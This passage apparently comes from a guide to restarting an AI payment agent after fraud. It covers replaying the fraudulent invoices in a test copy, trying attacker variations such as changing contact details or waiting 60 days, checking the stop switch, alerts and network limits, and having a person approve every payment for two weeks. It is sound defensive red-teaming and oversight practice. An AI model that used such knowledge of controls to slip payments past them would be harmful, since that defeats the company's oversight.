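Before the agent restarts, the company replays the three invoices and the portal change in its test copy, where the new rule should hold every payment. It then tries variations, such as a thief changing the contact details first or waiting 60 days. A replay alone would prove little because other flaws may remain. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about, and its agents found another within two days. Staff also check that the stop switch, the alerts and the network limits still work.

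The owner records the remaining risk and who accepted it. For the first two weeks after the restart, a person approves every payment, about 140 in all. That is too many to check carefully for long, but this period gives the company time to see whether the new rule holds the right payments.
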